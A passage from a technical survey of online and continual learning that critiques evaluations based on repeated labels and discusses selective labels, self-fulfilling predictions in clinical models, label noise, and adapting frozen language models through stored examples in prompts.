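2. When the true label arrives, the system finds the stored examples whose feature vectors are closest to the new one.
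3. It takes one gradient step on the new example and those neighbours together.
4. It stores the new example and, if the memory is full, deletes the oldest.

RAM-OL is a form of replay that chooses similar examples instead of random ones. If conditions resemble an earlier period that is still in memory, the similar examples add training data for those conditions.

Old neighbours can also mislead, so a "gated" version limits their age, drops those that are much less similar than the best match, and minimises

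$$L = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big(\ell_t + \alpha \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j\Big)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on the new example, $\ell_j$ is the loss on neighbour $j$, and $w_j$ is a weight that grows with similarity. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, the neighbours together get no more weight than the new example.

Du tested both versions on three streams. Apart from Electricity, the task was to predict whether the total consumption of 370 electricity customers would rise, or whether a flight would be late. These are average accuracies over three runs:

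| Stream | Network alone | With neighbours | With gated neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 83.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Customers' consumption | 64.7% | 71.8% | 70.5% |
| Flight delays | 73.4% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The largest gain is the least certain, because the network alone had a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs on that stream. With neighbours, the standard deviation was about 0.1, so the memory at least made training more stable. It also made training take 1.4 to 2.3 times as long.

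On Electricity, RAM-OL's best average accuracy is 84.6%, below the 85.33% from repeating the last label. The two figures are comparable because both come from a stream of 45,312 records with the same kind of up-or-down label, and both tests score each prediction before revealing the label. Du rescaled the inputs, but that can't affect the baseline, which ignores them. It isn't entirely clear how Du calculated the average, but the best "final" accuracy, 84.5%, is also below the baseline.

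The gap amounts to about 340 predictions. RAM-OL may still do more than repeat labels, since it may correctly predict some changes of label, which the baseline always misses. But Du compared RAM-OL only with the same network without a memory, so readers can't tell from the paper that a rule with no parameters does better. About three quarters of the neighbours that RAM-OL retrieved had the same label as the new example, whereas the immediately preceding record has the same label 85% of the time.

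### A classifier that never sees the image

Large image streams have the same problem. Adaptive Continual Memory, by Prabhu and colleagues, is a nearest-neighbour memory that uses features from a fixed ResNet-50. A small network, trained on an early part of the data and then fixed, reduces each feature vector to 256 numbers.

Prabhu and colleagues report that the memory improved on existing methods by more than 20% on two datasets, CGLM (the landmark photographs) and CLOC (the geolocation stream). Accuracy on held-out photographs from the whole period of the stream, which measures how much the system has retained, was about 20 points higher on both. The gain in online accuracy was much larger on CGLM than on CLOC.

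Replacing the nearest-neighbour vote with a fixed classifier on the same features lowered online accuracy on CGLM by 20 to 30 points. The stored labels therefore matter, but this result doesn't show whether they help the system recognise landmarks or just let it repeat recent answers.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, measured how accurate a classifier could be by relying only on repeated labels. Their "blind" classifier predicts the most common of the last $K$ labels without using the images. On CGLM, which has 10,788 possible landmarks, it was right 50% of the time using only the last label, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, it reached 17% accuracy using the last ten labels, not far below the 20% for simple replay, although replay learned in batches and so had slightly older labels.

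They then built OverAdapt to exploit this weakness in the measure. It uses a fixed ResNet-50, pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, and trains only the last layer, always on the newest examples. On CGLM its online accuracy was 82%, more than 30 points above that of Adaptive Continual Memory. That puts Adaptive Continual Memory at roughly 50%, about the same as the blind classifier.

OverAdapt beats the blind classifier by 32 points, so it uses the images. One plausible explanation for the lead is that the stream switches among a few landmarks at a time. The last layer could then learn to favour those few, and the model would need the image only to tell them apart.

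### Near-future accuracy

To remove the advantage of repetition, Hammoud and colleagues tested each classifier on slightly later inputs. If $f_t$ is the classifier after it has learned from label $t$, its near-future accuracy is

$$A^{(S)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\big]$$

Setting the gap $S$ to 0 gives ordinary online accuracy. The blind classifier did no better than chance once $S$ reached 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, or a little over a day of uploads. The experiments used the smallest such gap so that the test data would still resemble the latest training data.

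The ranking reversed. The table compares OverAdapt with a network that trains all its layers on random examples from the entire past:

| Test on CGLM | OverAdapt | Whole network, random past examples |
|---|---|---|
| Next inputs (online accuracy) | 82% | 34% |
| Inputs 256 steps later (near-future accuracy) | about 12% | about the same as online |
| Held-out photographs from all periods (retention) | 5% | 42% |

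The first row measures accuracy on the stream itself, where each prediction can draw on the labels just before it. The second measures whether what the system has learned still works a little later, and the third measures whether it can still classify earlier kinds of data. OverAdapt is by far the worse choice unless the user needs only the next prediction and always supplies the correct label for the previous input, in which case it is by far the better one.

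Near-future accuracy also indicates how a classifier will perform when labels are delayed. A classifier that has learned up to step $t$ and predicts input $t+1+S$ is in the same position as one whose labels arrive $S$ inputs late. If an operator's labels take a day to arrive, the system's accuracy will therefore be close to the near-future accuracy on CLOC, however well it does in a test with immediate labels.

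Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining past information and adapting to new data go together. In another of their experiments, however, training on batches of half new data and half random past examples gave clearly higher near-future accuracy on CLOC than training on random past examples alone, but only about half the retention. Recent data can therefore improve predictions a day ahead while causing the model to lose older knowledge.

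They also acknowledge that the measure may not capture rapid adaptation. It removes the effect of repeated labels, but neighbouring photographs may resemble each other in other ways. With a gap of 16,384 photographs, the measure also doesn't count a quick response to a change that lasts only a few hours.

### How the memory did in the retest

The retest included Adaptive Continual Memory under two computing budgets. The fast stream allowed one network update per batch, and the slow stream allowed ten on CGLM and five on CLOC.

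On the fast stream, the memory had the highest near-future accuracy on CGLM, at 29%. The next best method reached 21%. It trained only its last layer, on random past examples, and had better features, from the Instagram images. On CLOC, simple replay and CosineFC, a replay variant whose last layer compares vectors by cosine, had the highest near-future accuracy, at about 13%, but the memory had the best retention, at 27%.

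The result changed on the slow stream, which allowed more computation. CosineFC scored highest on both datasets, with 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. The memory takes no gradient steps, so it would remain at 29% on CGLM. Once the system had enough time to change its features, doing so raised accuracy more than storing examples did.

In the comparison with OverAdapt, training the whole network on random examples gave 34% on CGLM. This is hard to reconcile with the other published results, because no network exceeded 21% on the fast stream, apparently with the same budget. The exact sizes of these gaps are therefore less certain than the reversal.

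Prabhu and colleagues ran their own near-future test, comparing their memory-based classifier with others that learned from the same fixed features. Theirs led by 5 to 10 points, which they took as evidence that it had not exploited repeated labels. But its lead in online accuracy had been about 10 points on CGLM and 20 on CLOC, so on CLOC the near-future lead was at most half as large. The memory-based classifier seems to generalise better than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin than its lead in online accuracy.

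### When repetition is a real gain

Whether the correlations between neighbouring labels are spurious, as Hammoud and colleagues call them, depends on how people will use the classifier. If the same label also occurs in runs during deployment, and the labels arrive in time, repeating recent labels gives the user more correct answers. Žliobaitė and colleagues show that the best prediction uses all available evidence, including the current input and past labels.

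They also give a simple way to combine the two. If the current input depends only on its own label, and not directly on the previous one, then

$$P(y_t \mid x_t, y_{t-1}) \propto \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{t-1})}{P(y_t)}\,P(y_t \mid x_t)$$

This is the re-weighting for label shift, with the new class shares set by the last label. On Electricity, about 42% of all labels are "up", but about 82% of the labels that immediately follow an "up" are also "up". Suppose the last label was "up" and the classifier gives "up" a probability of 0.4. The correction raises this to about 0.81 and changes the prediction from "down" to "up". The corrected prediction would be "down" only if the classifier gave "up" a probability below about 0.13.

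A second method adds the last label to the classifier's inputs. Both methods greatly improved ordinary classifiers on Electricity and Covertype, but mostly to about the level of the baseline that repeats the last label, or slightly above it. Adding the second-to-last label helped a little, and adding older labels didn't help.

A mixture of a fixed model and a labelled memory could include a third component that predicts a repeat of the last label, for example by giving that label a probability of 0.85 and dividing the rest among the other labels. The final Bayesian mixing weights would then show whether repetition alone predicted better than the memory.

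Accuracy gained by repeating recent labels doesn't reflect better recognition of the inputs. If someone uploads 20 photographs of the same tower and labels each one, the classifier can get the last 19 right by repeating the previous label, yet it may still fail to recognise the tower next summer. On the Electricity dataset, repeating the previous label misses every change in price direction, which may be what a trader wants to predict.

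Repetition also depends on prompt labels. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, tested a decision tree with drift detection that normally learned from every label. They measured it by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $p$ is the classifier's accuracy and $p_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy it would get by making the same predictions in random order. When the tree could learn only once every 50 inputs, kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on Electricity and from 0.63 to 0.19 on a stream of photographs of outdoor objects.

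### What a convincing test needs

A comparison with the unadapted model shows whether adaptation helps, but not how. Several inexpensive additions would make the answer clearer:

- Report the accuracy of always predicting the most common label, of repeating the last label, and of predicting the most common of the last few.
- Give the unadapted model the last label, through the correction above or as an extra input. If most of the gain from adaptation then disappears, it came from repetition.
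- Report accuracy separately for inputs whose label differs from the one before. Repeating the last label scores zero on these.
- Shuffle the inputs within each class while keeping the order of the labels. A method that improves accuracy just as much on this stream isn't responding to drift in the inputs.
- Measure near-future accuracy and, if old conditions may return, retention.

Žliobaitė and colleagues also propose Kappa-Temporal, a version of kappa that replaces $p_{\text{chance}}$ with the accuracy of repeating the last label. On Electricity, Kappa-Temporal is −0.28 for Souza and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier, −0.05 for RAM-OL, and 0.22 for leveraging bagging, an ensemble of decision trees that reached 88.6% accuracy in Žliobaitė's tests.

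Kappa-Temporal can mislead when one label is rare. In a dataset where only 3% of days have high ozone, always predicting a normal day is right 97% of the time, while repeating the last label is right 95% of the time. A classifier that never detects high ozone therefore gets a positive score. Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend taking the geometric mean of the two kappas instead, counting any negative value as zero. Souza and colleagues think Kappa-Temporal eases the problem of badly chosen data without solving it. They add that it doesn't suit methods that receive no true labels, since its baseline repeats the last true label.

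The choice of streams can also change which method looks better. Souza and colleagues compared two drift detectors on three sets of three real streams. One detector did better on the first set, the other did better on the third, and there was no clear difference on the second. Du's three streams would therefore be too few to establish how well RAM-OL works in general, even if the baseline were not missing.

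Recent papers vary in how many of these checks they include. The RAM-OL paper includes only the comparison with the same network. Gower-Winter and Krempl's paper, from November 2026, is much more thorough. It tests 15 decision-tree methods on 24 streams and reports two baselines, predicting the most common label and repeating the last label. Repeating the last label gave a kappa of 0.84 on Covertype and 0.88 on the outdoor objects, compared with 0.57 and 0.80 for the best tree. On Electricity it tied for first place. But its kappa was below 0.2 on 19 of the 24 streams, so the problem is severe on a few popular benchmarks and minor on most of the others.

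Gower-Winter and Krempl left both baselines out of their summary chart and measured neither near-future accuracy nor retention. Their method discards stored examples that conflict with recent ones and builds a new tree every 50 inputs. It had the best average rank, but it scored 0.52 on Electricity, while repeating the last label scored 0.63. Part of that gap arises because the baseline uses every label immediately, whereas new labels don't affect the trees until the next rebuild.

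## What happens when the feedback is selective, wrong or shaped by the model?

Even a test with all of these checks depends on the labels it receives. In many deployments, people act on the predictions, and their actions determine which labels arrive and sometimes what those labels are.

### Learning only from approved cases

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where the data include whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released that person. The labelled cases therefore aren't a random sample. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, in which only patients selected for a definitive test get a reliable diagnosis.

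Adapting to such labels can make an accurate classifier worse. Suppose half of all applicants have savings and repay 90% of the time, while the other half have none and repay 50% of the time. The fixed model predicts these rates correctly, and the lender approves anyone whose repayment probability is at least 70%. Only applicants with savings get loans, so 90% of the revealed labels are "repaid", compared with 70% in the training data.

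A system that corrects for label shift by counting revealed labels would overestimate how often borrowers repay, even though nothing has changed. For an applicant without savings, it multiplies the repayment probability of 0.5 by 0.9/0.7 and the default probability of 0.5 by 0.1/0.3. After rescaling, the repayment probability is 0.79, so the lender starts approving people who default half the time. A labelled memory has a similar problem because it contains only applicants with savings. It gives everyone about 0.9, and a mixing weight of ½ raises applicants without savings from 0.5 to the threshold of 0.7.

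If a lender approves too many applicants, new defaults will eventually correct the mistake, but excessive caution can last forever. Suppose a group of applicants repays 80% of the time, and the lender stops lending to any group whose first ten loans show a repayment rate below 70%. There is about a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten will repay. The lender then gets no more labels from that group and never discovers the error. Learning theorists call this "apple tasting", and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner never sees the label when it predicts 0.

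### Random approvals and importance weighting

The usual fix is to approve some applicants at random and give their labels more weight. If the lender approves 10% of applicants without savings, then out of 1,000 applicants it makes 50 extra loans, and 25 of them default. The raw repayment rate is 475 out of 550, or 86%. Importance weighting divides each label by the probability that the lender approved the loan, so each of the 50 counts ten times. The weighted total is 700 repaid loans out of 1,000, which is the correct rate of 70%.

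Fewer random approvals cost less but produce noisier estimates. If the lender randomly approves 1% of the 500 applicants instead of 10%, only two or three loans default, but five borrowers now represent all 500. The standard error of the estimated repayment rate rises from about 4 percentage points to 11. With no random approvals, the lender has no repayment data from this group to weight.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses real data of this kind from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Its ordinary accepted loans went bad 39% of the time, while 1,967 loans that it approved at random went bad 66% of the time. That is about 530 more bad loans than in the same number of ordinary loans. These extra bad loans would have cost about $117,000, given the average loan that the paper assumes ($375 at 17% interest) and a loss of half the amount due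 on each bad loan.

The random loans served as a test set for models trained on the accepted loans. Weighting the accepted loans to resemble all applicants raised AUC only from 0.798 to 0.804, because weighting can't add the kinds of applicant that the lender always rejects. The best method added estimated labels for a few carefully chosen rejected applicants and reached an AUC of 0.817.

The bias affected evaluation more. Estimates of AUC from accepted loans alone were typically off by 0.12, and weighting didn't help. Kozodoi and colleagues then drew the missing labels at random from an existing model's predicted probabilities of default and averaged the results over many repetitions, which cut the error to 0.01. Online accuracy has the same weakness if the operator can calculate it only for approved cases.

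*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can make predictions as bad as the model allows. In its example, every loan applicant would repay, but the model has a single parameter and can't raise one group's probability without lowering the other's. Trained on all the labels, it would at best give everyone a 50% probability. If it starts out slightly favouring a group that makes up 10% of applicants, only that group gets loans, and all of them repay. Retraining on those repayments pushes the parameter to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a repayment probability below 1%.

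Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy assumes that similar applicants have similar repayment probabilities. Suppose the probability can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance. If an accepted applicant has a probability of 0.6, a rejected applicant one unit away must have a probability between 0.45 and 0.75. The method then trains the classifier against roughly the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, it came closer than the alternatives to a model trained on every label. However, the lender can't work out this limit on change from accepted loans alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small set of random approvals.

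Disagreement between human decision-makers can replace some of the randomness, because a lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would hold. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such cases to evaluate models. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom every expert would turn down never appear in the labelled data, so the model can only extrapolate to them.

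Random decisions may also be unacceptable. After a cardiac arrest, for example, treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for those patients using experts' estimates of what would have happened, though these estimates may be wrong.

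### When a prediction makes itself true

Even when every input gets a label, the model's prediction may have influenced that label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and doctors switch from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will then look correct in the record.

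Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die whatever the model predicts. The model flags 70 of them as likely to die, but also flags 180 of the 900 who would survive with treatment. Its true accuracy is 79%. If all 180 die because of the prediction, the record contains 30 errors and online accuracy is 97%. Nearly two thirds of the recorded deaths are then patients the model wrongly flagged.

Adam and colleagues simulated this process with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays from 1996 to 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. They trained models on the first two years of data and then updated them yearly. The initial decision thresholds gave a false positive rate of 20%, meaning the models flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. After each update, the simulation reset the threshold to give the same rate on the recorded data. In the main scenario, the simulation recorded every false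 alarm as a death.

The false positive rate on clean test data kept rising, and the threshold explains much of the increase. After the first round, the 180 wrongly flagged patients no longer count as survivors. If the operator then sets the threshold from the newest data alone, flagging 20% of the remaining 720 adds another 144, and the true rate becomes 324 out of 900, or 36%. The next round brings it to 49%. The rate rose more slowly in the simulation, which also used the original training data to set the threshold.

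AUC can completely miss a rise in false alarms. In one test, logistic regression's false alarms multiplied while its AUC stayed stable, because it still ranked patients about as well as before. With a random forest, yearly updates improved AUC when the labels were clean, but when the labels were corrupted, the updated model did worse than one that was never updated.

The increase in false positives also depended on the update method. A single gradient step on the newest batch, the method closest to online adaptation, caused the largest increase. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst choices, while methods that kept the original training data did best. The increase was slower when doctors followed the model only some of the time.

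In a second simulation, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*) found that frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the system kept all its data. Frequent updates did more damage with a sliding window, which drops older examples. A small memory of recent labels is also a sliding window, so it would probably be vulnerable. The fixed model beside it at least keeps what it learned from data that its predictions had not affected.

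In both simulations, the most effective practical defence was to leave out every patient the model had flagged. In the 2020 study, this came close to removing exactly the corrupted labels. But the system then learns nothing from the cases it flags, so this defence replaces the feedback loop with selective labels.

An annotator who sees the prediction before giving a label can create a similar loop. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions both before and after they see the prediction. They consider this practical only for a random fraction of patients, because it interrupts normal work.

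### When a prediction prevents the outcome

An accurate warning can also produce a label that makes it look wrong. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of dying, and the model's warnings lead to treatment that halves it. A model retrained on the results will estimate their risk at 20%. If doctors then stop treating such patients, the risk goes back to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem when a new score replaces one that already guides treatment.

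Some evidence comes from CHARTwatch, a system that has warned doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and patient records. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The results best matched a scenario in which an alert had about a 10% chance of saving the patient.

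Simulated retraining based on these observations reduced AUC by less than 2% each time, but the losses added up. Removing patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate may reduce these losses. The effect is much milder than in the intensive-care simulations, which assumed that doctors always believed the model's predictions and that every false alarm ended in death.

### Performative prediction

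Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They treat the data as a function of the deployed model: model $\theta$ produces the distribution $D(\theta)$. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces as well as any alternative would:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(x,y,\theta)\big]$$

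A deployed classifier can influence the data it is later retrained on. Repeated retraining still converges to a model that further retraining would not change if the loss function is suitably well behaved and changes in the model affect the data weakly enough.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines the case where predictions strongly affect outcomes. In the simplest version, the average outcome for input $x$ is $s(x) + \beta h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the current prediction, $\beta$ is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome, and $s(x)$ doesn't depend on the model. For example, a video might hold viewers for two minutes on its own merits, but longer if the platform predicts a longer viewing time and promotes the video.

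With $\beta = 0.5$, a first prediction of 2 minutes leads to predictions of 3, then 3.5, and eventually 4. With $\beta = 1.2$, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this, because each retraining then gives $(s + \beta h)/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 1.2$ and $\delta = 1$, the prediction settles at 2.5 minutes, which is too low because the actual viewing time is then 5 minutes. However, if $\beta$ is the same for every video, the model still ranks the videos by $s$.

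Mixing with a fixed model has a similar stabilising effect. If a memory reproduces the latest outcomes and has a constant mixing weight of ½, only half of the feedback enters the next prediction. A $\beta$ of 1.2 then acts like 0.6, and the predictions settle.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment, so stable performance doesn't mean the model is safe. If the model gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, that may even mean that treatment is helping.

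### What one wrong label does

Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the prediction, such as an annotator's mistake. The damage from each wrong label depends on how the system learns.

Suppose the fixed model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and the mixing weight is ½. If the memory's only similar entry has the wrong label, the correct label's probability falls to 0.4 and the system makes a mistake. Adding nine equally similar entries with the correct label raises that probability to 0.85. One wrong label is therefore most harmful for rare inputs and new classes, where the memory has few other similar entries.

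A gradient step usually has a smaller effect on any one prediction, but it affects more inputs. For a two-label classifier with log loss, the size of the step is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the label not reported in the feedback. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, wrong feedback causes a step 99 times as large as correct feedback does. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature vector of length 1, one wrong label lowers that probability only to 0.989, but it takes more than 90 correct labels on the same input to undo the change.

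One wrong label among 10,000 retraining examples is only 0.01% of the data, but a large network may still memorise it. Adam and colleagues found that when the initial false positive rate was 20%, deeper networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

| | Which predictions it affects | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled memory | Those for similar inputs | Delete the entry, if it has its own cell |
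| Gradient step | Those for any input with overlapping features | Restore earlier parameters and repeat the later updates |
| Retraining | Potentially all, usually very slightly | Delete the example and retrain |

*MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, notes that retraining a model from scratch can be slow and expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to remove an example's influence without doing so.

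Writing to memory selectively makes label noise worse. A Labeled Memory Network stores an example when its prediction disagrees with the revealed label, and wrong labels tend to cause such disagreements. Suppose the system is right about 90% of inputs and 5% of labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 labelled examples, it stores about 95 correctly labelled ones that it misclassified and about 50 with wrong labels, so about a third of the new entries are wrong. A wider margin would lower that share, because the system would also store examples it classified correctly but was unsure about.

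### Filtering, limits and rollback

Filtering is meant to catch wrong labels before they do harm. *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) found that noisy labels made forgetting worse in networks that replay stored examples. Its method, which filters examples before storing them, outperformed many combinations of existing continual-learning and noisy-label methods.

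Filters for wrong labels work less well when the model caused the errors, because those errors agree with its predictions. Adam and colleagues tested three filters, including one that dropped examples on which the model had low confidence. On income data, all three did better than chance at finding random errors, but errors from a feedback loop were harder to find. On credit data, none of the three did better than chance at finding feedback-loop errors.

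A filter that rejects surprising labels also rejects the first signs of concept drift. The operator can instead hold a surprising label until a few similar ones from independent sources confirm it, but this delays adaptation.

Deliberately false labels are harder to handle than random noise because an attacker can concentrate them where they do the most damage. For example, a spammer might report their own messages as legitimate. Limiting how much any one example can change the classifier helps even when a false label goes undetected.

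A constant mixing weight limits how much false labels in the memory can change a prediction. If the memory's weight is 0.4, for example, its labels can't overturn a prediction to which the fixed model gives a probability above about 0.83, whether those labels are true or false. A mixing weight learned from past losses gives weaker protection, because false labels that agree with the memory's predictions also increase the memory's weight.

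For gradient updates, the operator can cap the size of each step. If the cap treats any error above 0.2 as 0.2, a wrong label on a confident prediction has about a fifth of the effect it would have without the cap. The cap weakens a correct label that reveals a sudden change just as much. Limiting the number of labels from each account is more selective, but an attacker with many accounts can get around it.

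Rollback repairs damage that the operator discovers later, such as a week of false labels from one source. To delete only that source's entries from a memory, the operator needs a record of where each entry came from. To restore earlier parameters and repeat the week's other gradient updates, the operator needs the original inputs and labels. If the mixing weight is learned from past losses, the operator also has to recalculate it, because the false labels affected it too.

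## Can a frozen large language model be adapted in the same way?

An operator can also adapt a large language model by storing each correction as a separate record, which makes mistakes easy to undo. Such a model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can classify an input if the text it receives, called the prompt, describes the task and lists the possible labels. Changing the model's weights (its parameters) is expensive, and customers who use the model over the internet often can't change them. They can instead store past inputs with their correct labels and include the most relevant ones in the next prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

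### From a labelled memory to a prompt

The cycle is the same as for a labelled memory, except that the system puts the stored examples into the prompt before the model predicts a label.

*Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026) describes this cycle for models that classify rows of a table instead of text. If $D_t$ is the set of labelled examples given to the model at step $t$, the prediction is $q_\theta(y \mid x_t, D_t)$, with fixed weights $\theta$. The system adapts only through a rule $U$ that chooses the next set:

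$$D_{t+1} = U\big(D_t, (x_t, y_t)\big), \qquad |D_{t+1}| \le B$$

Here $B$ is the largest number of examples allowed. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) uses a simpler rule with no such limit, adding a few random examples of each class at every stage and never deleting any. Its model assigns zero probability to a class without stored examples. A language model can predict such a class if the prompt lists its name, because the model may have learned the name's meaning during training.

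### What replaces the mixing weight

A nearest-neighbour language model makes two predictions and averages them with a weight that the operator sets. When the examples are in the prompt instead, the network combines them with what it learned in training and makes a single prediction. *LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as mixing in "token space", where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads.

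The influence of the examples can depend on their number, their similarity to the input, their position in the prompt and the wording of the instructions. The operator can change all of these, but none of them sets the influence to a known value. The extra log loss that the examples can cause also has no limit, whereas a constant mixing weight of ½ limits it to 0.69 on any input. If misleading examples lower the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.01, the log loss rises by 4.4.

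One safeguard is to test each change before keeping it. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a system that classifies images and collects human feedback on some of its answers. The system adds the feedback to the prompt only if a check on images it has already processed shows that the model remains stable. The check can't detect worse performance on kinds of input that haven't appeared yet.

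The operator could also run the model twice, with and without the examples, and average the two sets of label probabilities. This restores the limit, but it requires a second run for every input and access to the probabilities as well as the final answer.

### Stored examples

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of memory on streams of tasks. In the classification task, the model chose among 49 diagnoses for each of 1,764 patients. The only feedback was whether each answer was right.

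This is much less informative than a revealed label. A correct answer confirms the label, but a wrong one rules out only one of the 49 diagnoses. The best method for a single model, Self-StreamICL, therefore stored only correct answers. For each new patient, it retrieved the 16 most similar stored cases. The table shows average accuracy for three inexpensive models of the time, and for the stronger GPT-4o:

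| Examples in the prompt | Three models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 70.6% |
| Fixed examples with true labels | 61.0% | 83.5% |
| Latest answers, marked right or wrong | 55.1% | – |
| Similar past answers, marked right or wrong | 54.0% | – |
| Similar past answers, correct ones only | 70.6% | 92.0% |

Fixed examples, with no learning from the stream, gave nearly half of the improvement for the three models and more than half for GPT-4o. The rest came from collecting and retrieving relevant cases.

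Wrong answers in the prompt lowered accuracy even when they were marked as wrong. One model's accuracy fell from 50.6% without examples to 43.6% when the prompt included similar past answers, both correct and wrong. With only correct answers, it rose to 69.5%.

If the memory stores only correct answers, a diagnosis that the model never gets right never enters it. The stream had 36 patients per diagnosis, so a diagnosis that the model identifies only 2% of the time has a 48% chance of never being stored. If the correct labels were revealed, the memory would have an example after the first patient with that diagnosis.

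Sharing a memory reduces this problem if the models have different strengths. When the three models took turns and stored their correct answers in a shared memory, accuracy reached 83.5%, compared with 76.0% for the best model using its own memory.

Repeating the last label can't explain these results. Wu and colleagues used equal numbers of patients with each diagnosis and shuffled them, so that strategy would be right only about 2% of the time. But shuffling removed any distribution shift, so the test measures how well the system learns a task, not how well it adapts to change. They also didn't compare the system with an obvious baseline, a simple vote among the retrieved cases without the language model.

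### When correct labels don't help

In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) gave the model correct labels and got much worse results. They simulated 20 days of sensor readings from an air-conditioning system, and the model had to decide for each hour whether something was wrong. The only fault was a filter that occasionally became blocked. After each round of predictions, a simulated expert corrected the labels, and the next prompt included the corrected labels alongside the model's earlier answers.

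For most versions of the system, accuracy fell in the first few rounds and stayed low. It was close to zero during a long period without faults, because the model kept raising alarms even though feedback showed the previous ones were false. Predicting the most common recent label would have been right almost every time in that period.

The models raised too many alarms even without feedback. In a separate test, the smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, found 99% of the abnormal hours, but its overall accuracy was 73%. These figures imply that it flagged about 97% of all hours.

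One version, GPT-4o given only the raw readings, did respond to the feedback. It returned to 100% accuracy during the period without faults but then missed the final fault. The labels seem to have influenced this version too much and most of the others too little. The study used one simulated stream, and its two models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

### A summary that the model rewrites

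LLM-as-RNN replaces the stored examples with a written summary of limited length. After each prediction, the system compares it with the true label and writes a sentence describing any error. The model then rewrites the summary, so it can add new conclusions and remove mistaken ones.

Lu and colleagues tested this on hospital records, where the task was to predict the main diagnosis at a patient's next visit. A second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the recorded diagnosis. These are the accuracies for three of the ten models tested:

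| History in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | 28.0% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Full records of all visits | 35.0% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
| A separate summary of each visit | 43.4% | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| One summary, rewritten after feedback | 55.2% | 58.0% | 64.3% |

All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/143, which suggests there were 143 test cases. The improvements in the last row are about 17 to 21 cases per model. They appear for all ten models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

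The benefit may come mainly from the feedback rather than the rewriting, because the other prompts, as the paper defines them, contain past records or summaries but no messages about earlier errors. One result also suggests this. When a language model's criticism replaced the true labels, the 8B model's accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 30.8%, lower than with the full records and no feedback. None of the comparison methods simply repeated the patient's last diagnosis, although doing so could work well for chronic conditions.

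A summary also spreads errors more widely than stored examples do, because a wrong sentence in the summary is part of every prompt until the model removes it, whereas a wrong example affects only the predictions for which the system retrieves it.

### Turning feedback into rules

A system can also turn feedback into general rules. *Smarter by the Moment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) keeps Self-StreamICL's examples and adds a short list of rules to each prompt. A language model writes the rules by comparing similar past cases that the system got right with ones it got wrong.

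They tested seven models on the same diagnosis task:

| Model | No examples | Correct examples | Examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.0% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.8% | 72.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.4% | 61.1% | 50.8% |
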